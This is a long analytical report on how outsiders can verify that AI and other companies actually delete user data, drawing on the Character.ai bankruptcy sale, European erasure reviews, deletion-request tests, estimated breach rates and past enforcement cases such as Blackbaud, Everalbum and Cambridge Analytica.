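Some observers thought the buyer would have less freedom. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old policy unless users consented to a change. Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025) reports that when 23andMe, a genetic testing company, went bankrupt in 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said the buyer must honour the original privacy terms. Consumer law might impose these duties even though the contract doesn't. But users would then need a regulator to enforce them, so it would be much safer to write the duty to delete into the court's order approving the sale.

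Judge Brendan Shannon first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, then ordered that one be appointed. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, announced the appointment for Oregon's attorney general on November 18. The opening bidder's identity caused another dispute. Smirks and Pangs was one day old when the company chose its $10 million offer, and the company asked to keep the backer's name confidential to protect the backer's investment strategy. The company later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the US Trustee then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, and the judge approved it on November 24.

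Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of Character.ai's technology, which does not include user data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs would run the platform, and the chats would move with it so that people could keep using their accounts. Character.ai also said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale. A hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the sale is expected to close around December 31.

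The exclusion of minors meets only part of the states' minimum demand. A child who gave a false age when signing up may still count as an adult. The announcement also doesn't mention chats that adult users wrote when they were minors, which the states wanted to keep out of any sale. The company hasn't promised to delete the accounts it doesn't transfer, and it may not be legally free to delete them. The states are investigating it and at least seven families have sued over suicides or other harms, so chats with minors are probably evidence.

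The sale also includes the company's models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built them and whether the company had the right to use the underlying data. If the company trained a model on minors' chats, leaving their accounts out of the sale would not remove the effects of that training.

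Adults who don't want a new owner to have their chats should delete their accounts before the sale closes and save a dated record of the request. Even then, according to ConductAtlas, Character.AI's terms let it keep a public character running after its creator deletes the account.

### Keeping records to catch misuse

Court orders and bankruptcies are rare, but companies keep records every day to detect misuse, and they mostly choose how long to keep them. Anthropic, for example, set a two-year period for flagged chats.

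The best argument for keeping records after a user deletes them is that if deletion took effect everywhere at once, someone who had used a chatbot to plan an attack could destroy the evidence in seconds. Some attacks are also visible only across many requests, as Anthropic argued when it ended zero data retention for its most capable models. A family may learn only weeks after a death that a chatbot was involved, and the logs may then be the only reliable evidence of what it wrote. Wrongly banned users may also need the records to appeal.

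The argument for deleting quickly is that a company can't guarantee it will use stored records only for safety. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the data for sale included risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. In the OpenAI case, logs the company normally kept for up to 30 days became possible evidence in a copyright dispute.

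Flagged users also may not have done anything wrong. A filter for signs of suicide risk will flag people in distress, so a rule that keeps flagged chats longest may apply to some of the most sensitive ones.

Keeping some records for a short time seems reasonable, but keeping them for years seems much harder to justify. The justifiable retention period depends on the age of the records that investigators use. Suppose that 95 of every 100 investigations needed only records from the previous 30 days. Keeping flagged chats for two years instead of 30 days would then help with at most five, and the company would have to argue that those five were unusually serious. A company that wants a long retention period should publish its own figures on this.

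OpenAI and Anthropic now let some businesses store the records themselves, which reduces what the provider holds. This works less well for individuals, who have no security team to receive a warning. It also leaves the evidence with the account holder, who may be the one misusing the model.

### Questions to ask before alleging a breach

A verifier should first find out which holds are in force. Court orders are the easiest to find because court dockets are usually public. For other holds, the verifier should ask the company for a list with start dates and legal grounds. If the company has good reasons to withhold the details, an independent auditor could inspect the list and report only the number of holds and whether one covers the record in question.

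The next step is to establish which accounts each hold covers. Suppose an auditor had searched OpenAI's systems on December 1, 2025 and found one of the following records.

| Record found | Would the preservation order explain it? |
|---|---|
| Chat that a US user of ChatGPT Plus deleted on June 1 | Yes, if it was in the segregated store |
| Chat that a German user of ChatGPT Plus deleted on June 1 | Only until the October agreement released it |
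| Chat that a ChatGPT Enterprise user deleted on June 1 | No, the order did not cover Enterprise |
| Log of a prompt sent on June 1 under zero data retention | No, OpenAI should not have had a log |
| Chat that a US user of ChatGPT Plus deleted on October 15 | Only if the Times had flagged the account |

A "no" in the table doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have a dated record of another exception, such as a safety investigation. The German chat is harder to judge because OpenAI's October update gave no date by which it would delete the conversations that the agreement had released, so the auditor would have to ask for one.

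The verifier also needs to know who can lift each hold. OpenAI and the publishers could negotiate an end to the preservation order, but the judge had to approve it. A company's own lawyers can usually lift an internal hold, but they have little reason to hurry. Deleting evidence too early can bring court penalties, while keeping it too long rarely does. A hold without a review date can therefore last for years after the dispute has ended. The company usually decides alone when to stop keeping safety records. In a bankruptcy, the court can impose conditions on the sale before approving it. Users should find out who will answer deletion requests after the sale.

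Finally, the verifier should check that deletion resumed when the hold ended. Someone has to switch the normal process back on and clear the backlog, and users can't see whether either has happened. An auditor could ask when users deleted each of the chats still awaiting erasure in ordinary storage, and look at the earliest date. If the deadline is 30 days and no other exception applies, that date should be no more than 30 days ago. The auditor should also count the records in the segregated store before and after the release. The count should fall by roughly the number of records released.

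## Estimating how often deletion and retention rules are broken

Before searching a company's servers, a verifier needs a rough idea of how often companies break deletion and retention rules, because this affects how much searching is worthwhile and how far to trust the company's word. Nobody appears to have published this rate for AI companies. The evidence comes from other kinds of organisation, and most of it measures something easier to observe than whether data were deleted, such as whether the organisation answered a request.

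### The European review of erasure

The largest recent review comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests under the GDPR. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 gathered facts, mostly with a shared questionnaire.

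Seventeen authorities found organisations that had no procedure for erasure requests, or had one that was incomplete or rarely reviewed. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure requests by default without giving a reason, and some deleted data from a backup only when the next backup overwrote it. Several authorities also found organisations that said they anonymised data instead of deleting them but only masked part of each record. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it "high".

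These fractions count regulators, not organisations. An authority that questioned 100 organisations could be among the seventeen whether it found one without a procedure or 90. The ratings are also loose. In the annex, the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), the Bulgarian authority rated compliance "high" while noting that many of the organisations that described their procedures did not have adequate ones.

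Most of the organisations also reported no erasure requests in the previous two years, so they had had no recent opportunity to break the rule. About 70% received fewer than ten a year. In Bulgaria, 14 of the 23 respondents had received none since at least 2022. More than half of the answers (431) came from public bodies, which often have a legal duty to keep their records. These organisations are therefore a poor guide to chatbot providers, whose users delete conversations every day.

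The answers are also mostly self-reports. A few authorities let organisations reply anonymously, and one respondent in Finland was unusually frank. The respondent wrote that colleagues did not always tell the data protection team about requests, because they saw them as "unpleasant" and "inconvenient for the research", and that managers told researchers orally to carry on in ways the team had not approved. The organisation would probably not have written this under its own name, but its anonymity also meant that the Finnish authority could not take corrective action against it.

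### How wide the uncertainty is

Only about 9.6% of the organisations contacted gave an answer. Suppose half of those respondents, or 382 organisations, had some defect, such as no plan for deleting data from backups. The rate among all 7,943 organisations contacted could then be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the 7,179 that did not answer had the defect, to about 95%, if all of them did.

If a share *r* of organisations respond and a share *p* of the respondents have the defect, the true rate lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these bounds is 1 − *r*, the share that did not respond, so surveying more organisations at the same response rate would not narrow it.

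Response rates varied greatly between countries. Four of the five authorities that contacted the most organisations heard back from between 0.6% and 14% of them, while the other fact-finding authorities reached at least 60%. With a 60% response rate, a defect in half of the respondents would mean a true rate between 30% and 70%, which is still wide but much more useful. (The overall rate of 9.6% is itself slightly too high, because some Spanish organisations passed the survey on to others that the authority had not contacted.)

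A verifier could narrow the range by assuming that the organisations that didn't answer were at least as likely to break the rules as those that did. In the example, the rate would then be between 50% and 95%. The EDPB gives some support for this assumption, listing the lack of a procedure for handling requests and fear of an investigation as possible reasons for not answering. However, it also lists summer holidays and outdated contact details, which have little to do with how well an organisation deletes data.

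Even if every organisation had responded, these figures would not measure the breach rate. An organisation without a written procedure may still delete everything it is asked to, and having an excellent procedure does not guarantee that no database has been forgotten.

### What inspectors found

The formal investigations come closer to measuring breaches, although each covered only three to nine organisations. French inspectors visited six companies and found that one had not handled the requests it received and gave no justification. All six visits followed complaints, so the sample probably overstates how common breaches are.

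In Slovenia, inspectors visited three transport services. A car-sharing company had a "delete account" button that only removed the app from the customer's phone. The company kept the profile until its retention period ended. It may have had a legal reason to keep the data in case of fines or accidents, but it did not tell customers that it had in effect refused their request. A public bus service deleted the app profile but kept the data linked to the customer's city card in separate storage, and did not tell the customer either. Services with automatic deletion often kept no record of what they had erased, and had to analyse their databases to answer the inspectors.

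The Danish authority used its formal powers to question six online casinos and found no major problems in how they handled requests. Three refused more than half of the requests they received, but the authority thought this was justified because laws against money laundering require casinos to keep records.

Two of these 15 organisations, the French company that ignored requests and the Slovenian car-sharing company, had a serious failure in handling live data. That is 13%, or 20% if the bus service counts as a third failure. For two failures in a random sample of 15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 40%. The sample was not random, and the Danish authority relied on written answers, so the real uncertainty is greater.

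Complaints are an even worse basis for a rate. The Danish authority closed 3,536 GDPR complaints over about two years, 532 of them about erasure. In most of those 532, it decided that the organisation should keep the data. Counting every complaint as a breach would therefore give far too high a figure. Complaint counts also omit cases where people never discover that their data was kept.

### Sending requests and watching what happens

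Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by sending requests themselves. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, Herrmann and Lindemann (2016) sent undercover requests to the vendors of 150 smartphone apps and the owners of 120 websites popular in Germany. The organisations failed to fulfil 43% to 48% of deletion requests. The test predates the GDPR, which brought much larger fines, so it is now more useful as history than as an estimate of current behaviour. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, cites another study in which a third of attempted account deletions were never completed.

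The most recent large test concerns data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues invented a man and asked 322 brokers registered in California to delete his data. State law gives a broker 45 days to tell the person what it did. Only 97 brokers (30%) reported an outcome. Many of the others may have considered the confirmation page on their website an answer, but acknowledging a request doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

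About 2.5% of the brokers, or roughly eight, gave a wrong answer, typically that they had deleted the fictitious man's data, when there was none to delete. This is direct evidence that some organisations confirm deletion without checking whether they hold any data. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the addresses the researchers had created for this test and a parallel test of requests to stop selling data.

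The 322 brokers were also the easier ones to contact. Another 86, about 17% of registered brokers after removing duplicates, had a broken website or form, or no contact details for deletion requests. The researchers left out 85 more because those brokers asked for information that the team could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number.

These results don't show how many brokers would have erased a real person's data. A silent broker may have searched its records, found nobody called Puzzolente and closed the case, or it may have suspected that the request was fake. Failing to report the result breaks a rule about communication, and brokers could break that rule much more or less often than they keep data after a deletion request.

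Van Kempen and colleagues collected response rates from earlier tests, and the rates depend heavily on the kind of organisation. Most of these tests used access requests, in which a person asks for a copy of their data.

| Years of test | Organisations | Request | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Online tracking services | Access | 58% |
| 2019 and 2021 | Popular websites | Access | 93% in both tests |
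| 2023 | Smartphone apps | Access | 81% |
| 2024 | People-search websites | Access or deletion | 82–100% |
| 2024–2025 | Data brokers in California | Access | 57% |
| 2025–2026 | Data brokers in California | Deletion | 30% |

Popular websites, which deal directly with their users, did much better than brokers and trackers. A large AI company is more like the websites.

Companies' own figures look better than the test results. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) examined the privacy policies of all 522 brokers then registered in California. Those that published figures generally reported fulfilling over 80% of requests. But 45% of brokers published no figures on requests, although the law required them to, and only 9% met every reporting duty. Among brokers that did report, 7% gave totals that did not match the sum of requests granted and denied. The 80% does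 not directly contradict van Kempen's 30%, since a broker can delete data without replying. Still, a verifier should not treat a published fulfilment rate as a measurement.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also tried the request pages of 250 brokers. After weighting the sample to represent all 522, they found that 43% did not let people exercise every privacy right, although 88% offered deletion. One broker made them solve eight CAPTCHAs in a row. Among the brokers that received fewer requests, 55% failed to offer every right, compared with 18% of those that received more. The EDPB likewise found that larger organisations, which get more requests, tend to have more formal procedures. Both findings suggest that companies that handle many deletion requests are less likely to neglect the basic process.

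Researchers could run a better test by using a real account, asking for deletion and then making an access request to see whether any data is left, as Van Kempen and colleagues propose for future work. This would catch a company that had only hidden the data, if the company searched everywhere and answered the access request honestly. That is a significant condition, because the 2023 test of smartphone apps found that developers seriously under-reported what they had collected.

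### Recovering data from used drives

Researchers can buy second-hand drives and examine the storage directly instead of relying on anyone's reply. For *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), Garfinkel and Shelat bought 158 used hard drives and could read 129 of them. The previous owners had properly wiped only 12 of those, a failure rate of 91%, although not every unwiped drive held sensitive files. In *Privacy for Sale* (2019), the erasure-software company Blancco and the data-recovery firm Ontrack reported finding sensitive data on 42% of 159 drives bought on eBay from sellers who said they had wiped them. Blancco profits from concern about this problem, so its figure deserves some caution.

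These rates are probably a poor guide to how often a large AI company's drives leak data. Many of the sellers were individuals or small businesses, and the samples exclude drives that their owners destroyed instead of selling. Large data centres often encrypt their drives and destroy them on site. The studies are more useful as evidence about whether assurances of deletion are reliable. The eBay sellers had little reason to lie about wiping a drive that the buyer could inspect, so many of them probably believed that deleting the files or reformatting the drive was enough.

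### Scores for AI companies' voluntary commitments

Researchers have scored AI companies on whether they keep their promises, but not on whether they delete data. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using what each company had made public. The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

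The average doesn't mean that a company has about a one in two chance of keeping its deletion commitments, because none of the eight commitments was a promise to delete anything. The scores also measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. The scores do suggest that outsiders will often find too little public evidence to check a promise.

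### A starting estimate for a large AI company

A verifier still needs a starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior. The estimates below give the probability that a thorough audit of a large AI company would find a systematic failure, meaning that at least one system keeps a whole class of records past the deadline with no exception on file. They assume that the commitment covers the data in question and exclude deliberate concealment, which these studies were not designed to detect.

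| Where the data sit | Estimate | Plausible range | Basis in evidence | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live systems | 20% | 5–40% | Two or three failures among 15 organisations under formal investigation | Whether AI companies resemble those 15 |
| Backups | 35% | 15–60% | Concerns from half of the European authorities | The number itself, since nobody counted failures |
| Derived data | 60% | 30–85% | Reports of weak anonymisation and of difficulty finding every copy | Almost everything |

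For live systems, the estimate assumes that the reasons to go below the inspectors' 13% to 20% roughly cancel out the reasons to go above it. The rate could be lower because a large AI company has automated deletion and constant practice at it, and because French inspectors chose which companies to inspect based on complaints. It could be higher because an AI company has far more systems than a bike-sharing service and changes them constantly, and because a short inspection can miss a forgotten system.

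The estimate should be higher for backups because they are harder to edit and easier to forget. Some organisations told the European authorities that they had trouble deleting data from older systems and large cloud services. Regular backups that expire on schedule are fairly safe. Failures are more likely when an engineer makes a copy outside the schedule, or when restoring a backup brings back deleted chats because nobody kept a list of the deletions to repeat. The estimate assumes that the company has stated how long it keeps backups. If it promised that every copy would be gone in 30 days but keeps backups for 90, a breach is nearly certain.

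Derived data include analytics tables, reviewers' notes, supposedly anonymous records and trained models. The EDPB found that some large organisations used weaker masking than mid-sized ones, so a company's size is less reassuring for derived data. French inspectors noted that a receipt is not fully anonymised if it still carries a customer number. Copies also spread to other companies. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of 25 mental health apps, warns that data an app has sent to an outside AI provider may remain in the provider's model weights after the app deletes its own copy. The 60% figure does not apply to derived data that a commitment exempts.

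The chance of at least one of the three failures can't be lower than 60%, the highest of the three estimates. If the failures were independent, it would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40), or about 79%. They probably share causes, such as a poor map of where data go, so around 70% seems reasonable.

This doesn't mean that 70% of deleted chats survive, because a company could have a systematic failure in one old analytics table and still erase almost every chat from its main database on time. No study gives the share of deleted chats that AI companies fail to erase on time. For the main database, that share is probably very low, because the same software handles every request and a fault affecting most users would be hard to miss.

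The verifier should update these estimates as evidence comes in. If a company writes that it has deleted everything from its live systems, the 20% estimate should barely change, because companies with a faulty process would usually write the same thing. If an auditor searches the live systems with a method that would detect four out of five systematic failures, and finds none, the probability of a failure falls from 20% to about 5%. If a search of derived data would detect only one failure in five, finding nothing would lower the probability from 60% to about 55%.

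## Learning from how past breaches were discovered

Past enforcement cases show who noticed that an organisation had kept data it should have deleted, and how long it took them to notice. A verifier can use these cases to judge whether a similar breach at an AI company would probably have been discovered by now.

### Blackbaud and the hacker's promise

Blackbaud sells fundraising and administrative software to charities, schools and hospitals, and hosts much of their data. It has about 45,000 customers, according to the news site The Record. In early 2020, a hacker logged in to one customer's database and moved from there into others. The hacker spent three months copying unencrypted data about millions of people, including Social Security numbers and bank details. Blackbaud discovered the breach when someone noticed a suspicious login on a backup server, according to Lalsinghani in the *Berkeley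 Technology Law Journal*.

After an investigation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in February 2024 that Blackbaud had kept data far longer than it needed to, including data from former customers. The Record reports that Blackbaud had also kept data about potential customers for years. Blackbaud had written retention policies but did not enforce them, according to the HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on health privacy. Its backup files, which held complete records of current and former customers, were not encrypted. Blackbaud settled, so no court tested these allegations.

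Blackbaud had promised customers "appropriate physical, electronic and procedural safeguards", which did not clearly commit it to deleting anything. The FTC treated the retention as unlawful in itself. The law firm Perkins Coie's *FTC brings first standalone Section 5 unfairness claims unreasonable data retention* describes this as a new kind of claim. It matters for verification because a regulator needs to show only that the company kept data unreasonably long, not that it broke a promise.

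The hacker went unnoticed for three months, but the excessive retention had gone on for years and might have continued for many more if nobody had broken in. A charity that had stopped using Blackbaud had no reason to ask what was still on the company's servers. The charity's donors were even less likely to ask, since many had probably never heard of Blackbaud.

After Blackbaud discovered the intrusion on May 20, 2020, the hacker threatened to publish the data. Blackbaud paid 24 Bitcoin in return for a promise to delete the stolen copy, but never verified that the hacker deleted anything. The payment was worth about $250,000 according to the FTC's announcement, or $235,000 according to Perkins Coie, which cites the complaint.

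It probably couldn't have, since it couldn't inspect any of the hacker's machines. The hacker had some reason to keep the promise, because future victims are less likely to pay a criminal known to break such promises. But that reason depends on victims finding out. In February 2024, when Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the servers of LockBit, a ransomware group, they found data from victims who had already paid.

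Blackbaud then took nearly two months to tell its customers about the hack, and told them they did not need to do anything. It knew by the end of July that the hacker had taken Social Security numbers and bank details, but waited another two months to say so. Some people therefore learned about this theft some four months after Blackbaud discovered the intrusion, from a company many of them had never dealt with directly.

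The final order, which the FTC approved in May 2024, requires Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needs and adopt a retention schedule, and bars it from misrepresenting how long it keeps data. If Blackbaud has another breach that it must report to another authority, it must also tell the FTC. This duty covers only security breaches, so Blackbaud could ignore its retention schedule without triggering it.

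### Everalbum and orders to delete models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos online from 2015 to 2020. When users deactivated their accounts, Everalbum warned them that they would "permanently lose access" to their photos. It was more explicit with at least some customers who asked about deleting their accounts, telling them that this would "permanently delete all photos and videos stored on your account as well". The company's privacy policy made similar promises.

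The FTC alleged in January 2021 that, until at least October 2019, Everalbum had not deleted the photos of any user who deactivated their account. The photos of someone who left in the app's first year could have stayed on its servers for about four years. Users couldn't see this because deactivation removed their own access to the photos. The FTC advised other companies that making data inaccessible to consumers while keeping it "won't suffice".

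The FTC did not explain how it found out that Everalbum had failed to delete users' photos. NBC News had reported in May 2019 that the company was using customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The deletion failure may have surfaced in an investigation that began with the facial recognition work. If so, the discovery was a matter of luck, because it depended on Everalbum also doing something more newsworthy with the photos.

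The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of deactivated users, the facial data it had created without consent, and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos. Lawyers call the forced deletion of such models algorithmic disgorgement. In 2019, the FTC had already ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. It imposed similar terms on the weight-loss company WW International in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

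These orders remove an important incentive, because a company that had to delete only the photos could keep most of the commercial benefit from using them. But it is much harder to check that a company has deleted every affected model. Someone first has to work out which models the photos influenced, including later versions built from earlier ones, and only the company is likely to have those records.

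Most of the evidence in Everalbum's case came from the company itself. Everalbum, which changed its name to Paravision in September 2021, had to report on its compliance after a year. The company said it had already deleted the training data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to publish the compliance report so that people would not have to file freedom-of-information requests for it. The FTC agreed in May 2021 but said it could redact trade secrets and other confidential commercial information, according to a letter quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

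Paravision's report describes, part by part, how the company complied with the order. It is a more useful certificate of deletion than most, because it addresses specific legal requirements and part of it is public. The order generally lasts 20 years, and the FTC can demand documents to monitor compliance. The maximum penalty was $43,280 per violation when the FTC announced the case. A false report would therefore be risky, but the report still relies on the company's own account of which models it had and what it did with them.

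An outsider would probably not notice if Paravision had not deleted one of the models. Customers cannot tell whose photos a facial recognition model was trained on, and Paravision could slightly improve an old model and rename it. An engineer who knew the model's history would be much more likely to recognise it.

### Complaints, insiders and admissions

People can complain to a regulator when a company ignores their deletion requests. In 2024, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, received several complaints about EXTIA, an engineering consultancy. Job applicants and former employees had asked the company to delete their data. The CNIL audited EXTIA in April 2025 as part of the European review of erasure and fined it €300,000 in July 2026. EXTIA had received two earlier reminders of its obligations.

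EXTIA received 265 erasure requests in 2024 and mishandled more than three quarters of them, according to CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals*. Most of the failures were about communication. EXTIA didn't tell 166 people what it had done, told another 27 late, and left 12 requests unprocessed, or about 4.5% of the total. EXTIA argued that its systems had automatically deleted the data of many applicants who never heard back, and the CNIL answered that EXTIA still had to tell them.

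The complaints worked because the applicants could see that nobody had replied. If EXTIA had sent all 265 people a message confirming deletion, the 12 whose data it still held would have had no obvious reason to complain, and the CNIL might never have visited.

Insiders can reveal that a confirmation of deletion was false. Facebook learned in 2015 that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had passed data from its users to Cambridge Analytica. It demanded certificates that the recipients had destroyed the data, and received them over the next two years. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, signed one. In March 2018 he told newspapers how the company had used the data, and The New York Times reported having seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica said it had deleted everything it received from Kogan's company.

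Facebook then announced it had received reports that "not all data was deleted". It had relied on signed deletion certificates for a year or more, and sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's offices only after the press reports. Facebook could use the certificates to hold the signers responsible, which has some value in a lawsuit, but it couldn't use them to find out whether the data still existed.

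Companies occasionally report their own breaches. Google's Street View cars, which photographed streets for its maps, also recorded personal data from people's unprotected Wi-Fi networks. In November 2010, Google promised the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that it would delete the British data, and the ICO understood that it had done so by December. In July 2012, Google wrote to the ICO that it still had some of the data, which its staff had found while manually checking thousands of disks. Nothing suggests that Google had meant to keep the data, and its original deletion process had evidently missed some disks. Outsiders had little chance of finding those disks, so the breach would probably have stayed unknown if Google had not checked again or had not reported what it found.

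MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, reported a much more serious failure in February 2019, when it told its inspectors that it had problems reviewing and deleting intercepted data. The inspectors investigated the following month. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had held some data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. People inside MI5 had known about serious risks well before the inspectors did. The inspectors had legal access and made regular visits, but they did not uncover the problem for more than four years. Much of the public detail emerged because two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, sued and obtained internal documents.

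In 2019 the technology site CNET reported that Amazon kept written transcripts of what people said to its voice assistant, Alexa, after they deleted the recordings. Amazon confirmed the practice in a letter to a US senator. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Amazon had failed to delete transcripts of children's speech from all its databases even when parents asked, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. A user who deleted a recording would have seen it disappear, as promised, while the transcript remained elsewhere.

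The table shows how long it took, after the data should have been deleted, for someone outside the responsible team to learn that it had not been.

| How it came to light | Organisation | What it kept | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | Blackbaud | Records of former customers | Years |
| Complaints, then an inspection | EXTIA | Data covered by 12 unprocessed requests | At most about 15 months before the audit |
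| Inspection | The Slovenian car-sharing company described earlier | Profiles of customers who pressed "delete account" | Not published |
| Insider | Cambridge Analytica | Facebook users' data | About one to two years after the certificates |
| Self-report | Google | Wi-Fi data from Street View cars | About 19 months |
| Self-report, then an inspection and court disclosure | MI5 | Intercepted data | More than four years |
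| Journalists | Amazon | Transcripts of deleted recordings | Not clear |
| Not published | Everalbum | Photos of all deactivated users | Up to about four years |

Court disclosure added detail to the MI5 case but did not start it. Litigation can still reveal a lot about deletion, because a judge can make a company hand over messages and answer questions under oath. Authors suing OpenAI, for example, learned that it had deleted two book datasets. However, lawyers ask for evidence relevant to their own claim, so they are unlikely to find an unrelated set of old conversations.

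### Why known cases are a biased sample

The table includes only breaches that somebody caught, so it is a poor guide to which breaches are most common. Suppose that 100 companies ignore deletion requests, and another 100 confirm deletion but leave a copy in an old analytics table. Complaints might expose 30 companies in the first group, while only one in the second might be found by chance. Anyone who counted enforcement decisions would then wrongly conclude that ignored requests were 30 times as common as leftover copies.

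Known cases also tend to make discovery look faster than it is, because a breach that began in 2024 and takes ten years to surface can't be on anyone's list yet. This matters especially for AI companies, since ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022. If one of its systems had kept deleted chats since the first month, that breach would now be only about as old as MI5's was when it was discovered.

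The absence of a scandal is therefore weak evidence that companies delete what they promise to delete. If systematic failures in live systems have a 30% chance of becoming public within a few years, hearing of none lowers the earlier estimate of 20% to about 15%. If failures in derived data have only a 5% chance, the earlier estimate of 60% falls to about 59%. The 30% and 5% are guesses, but the chance for derived data should clearly be much smaller.

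### How regulators supervise AI developers

One might expect regulators to fill this gap by checking before anyone complains. Britain and Ireland both have programmes for AI developers and published results in autumn 2026.

The ICO set up its programme in 2025 to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. It chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

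Most of the known changes are to companies' documents. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. According to the same article, Apple promised to add details about its training data and filters to its privacy documentation and to its legal assessment of why it may use the data. The companies also promised better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of their own safeguards.

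None of this required the ICO to search a company's servers. Stan and Privacy Laws & Business both describe scrutiny and engagement that ended in commitments, and neither mentions an inspection. This fits the ICO's 2025 strategy, which proposed to "secure assurances" from model developers but to audit the police's use of facial recognition, according to Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioners Office launches AI and biometrics strategy*. The ICO evidently chose the lighter method for AI developers, although it has the legal power to compel an inspection.

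The programme also had other priorities. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists the programme's five topics as transparency, the lawful basis for using data, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and highly sensitive data such as health information. Erasure is one of the rights, but retention was not a separate topic. A company could satisfy the ICO on all five without showing that it deletes conversations on time.

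It made sense to have companies explain their processes before testing them. Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* reports that when the ICO consulted the industry in 2024, it received no verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) adds that the ICO accepts that current training methods make it technically hard to comply with UK data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government.

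The ICO says it is "monitoring developers' progress against their commitments" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Publishing what each company promised, the deadline and the kind of evidence the ICO accepted would also help outsiders. The ICO can confirm that Anthropic has changed a privacy policy by reading the new version, but it would need test requests or access to the systems to confirm that a better deletion process works.

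Ireland's regulator matters even more for AI companies because many large technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, making the regulator their lead supervisor under the GDPR. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator tries to influence a product's design before launch. It keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries.

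Supervision before launch can prevent breaches that would be expensive to fix later. For example, a supervisor could persuade a company to label every copy of a conversation with an expiry date. But a product has no real users before launch, so the company cannot yet have missed a deletion deadline. The supervisor can only judge plans, and if the process is voluntary, it depends heavily on what the company chooses to explain. The Commission's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but have no separate section on deletion.

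The British and Irish programmes are therefore best treated as checks on design and documentation. If a company took part in either and the regulator reported no deletion failure, that is very weak evidence that its deletion works. A formal investigation, like the ICO's into xAI, could produce much stronger evidence, but only if the investigators ask about retention. The ICO is currently asking about how Grok processes personal data and its potential to generate harmful sexualised images.

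### Breaches that would probably stay hidden

If a chat has disappeared from the user's screen but remains in an analytics table, nobody outside the company has a reason to ask about it. Theft of the table may reveal it, as the hack did at Blackbaud, but only if the company detects the theft and investigators ask why the data were there. Thieves who want to use the data quietly will avoid drawing attention to them.

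A breach can also end before anyone looks. Suppose a fault makes a company keep one batch of deleted chats for 60 days instead of 30. An inspector who visits on one random day a year has about an 8% chance (30 in 365) of arriving while the overdue chats are still there. Once they are gone, only the company's logs could reveal the fault, if it kept any. The same problem arises when prompts from a business customer with zero data retention end up in a debugging log for a week. Enforcement cases mostly concern data that organisations kept for months or years, perhaps because short breaches are hard to catch.

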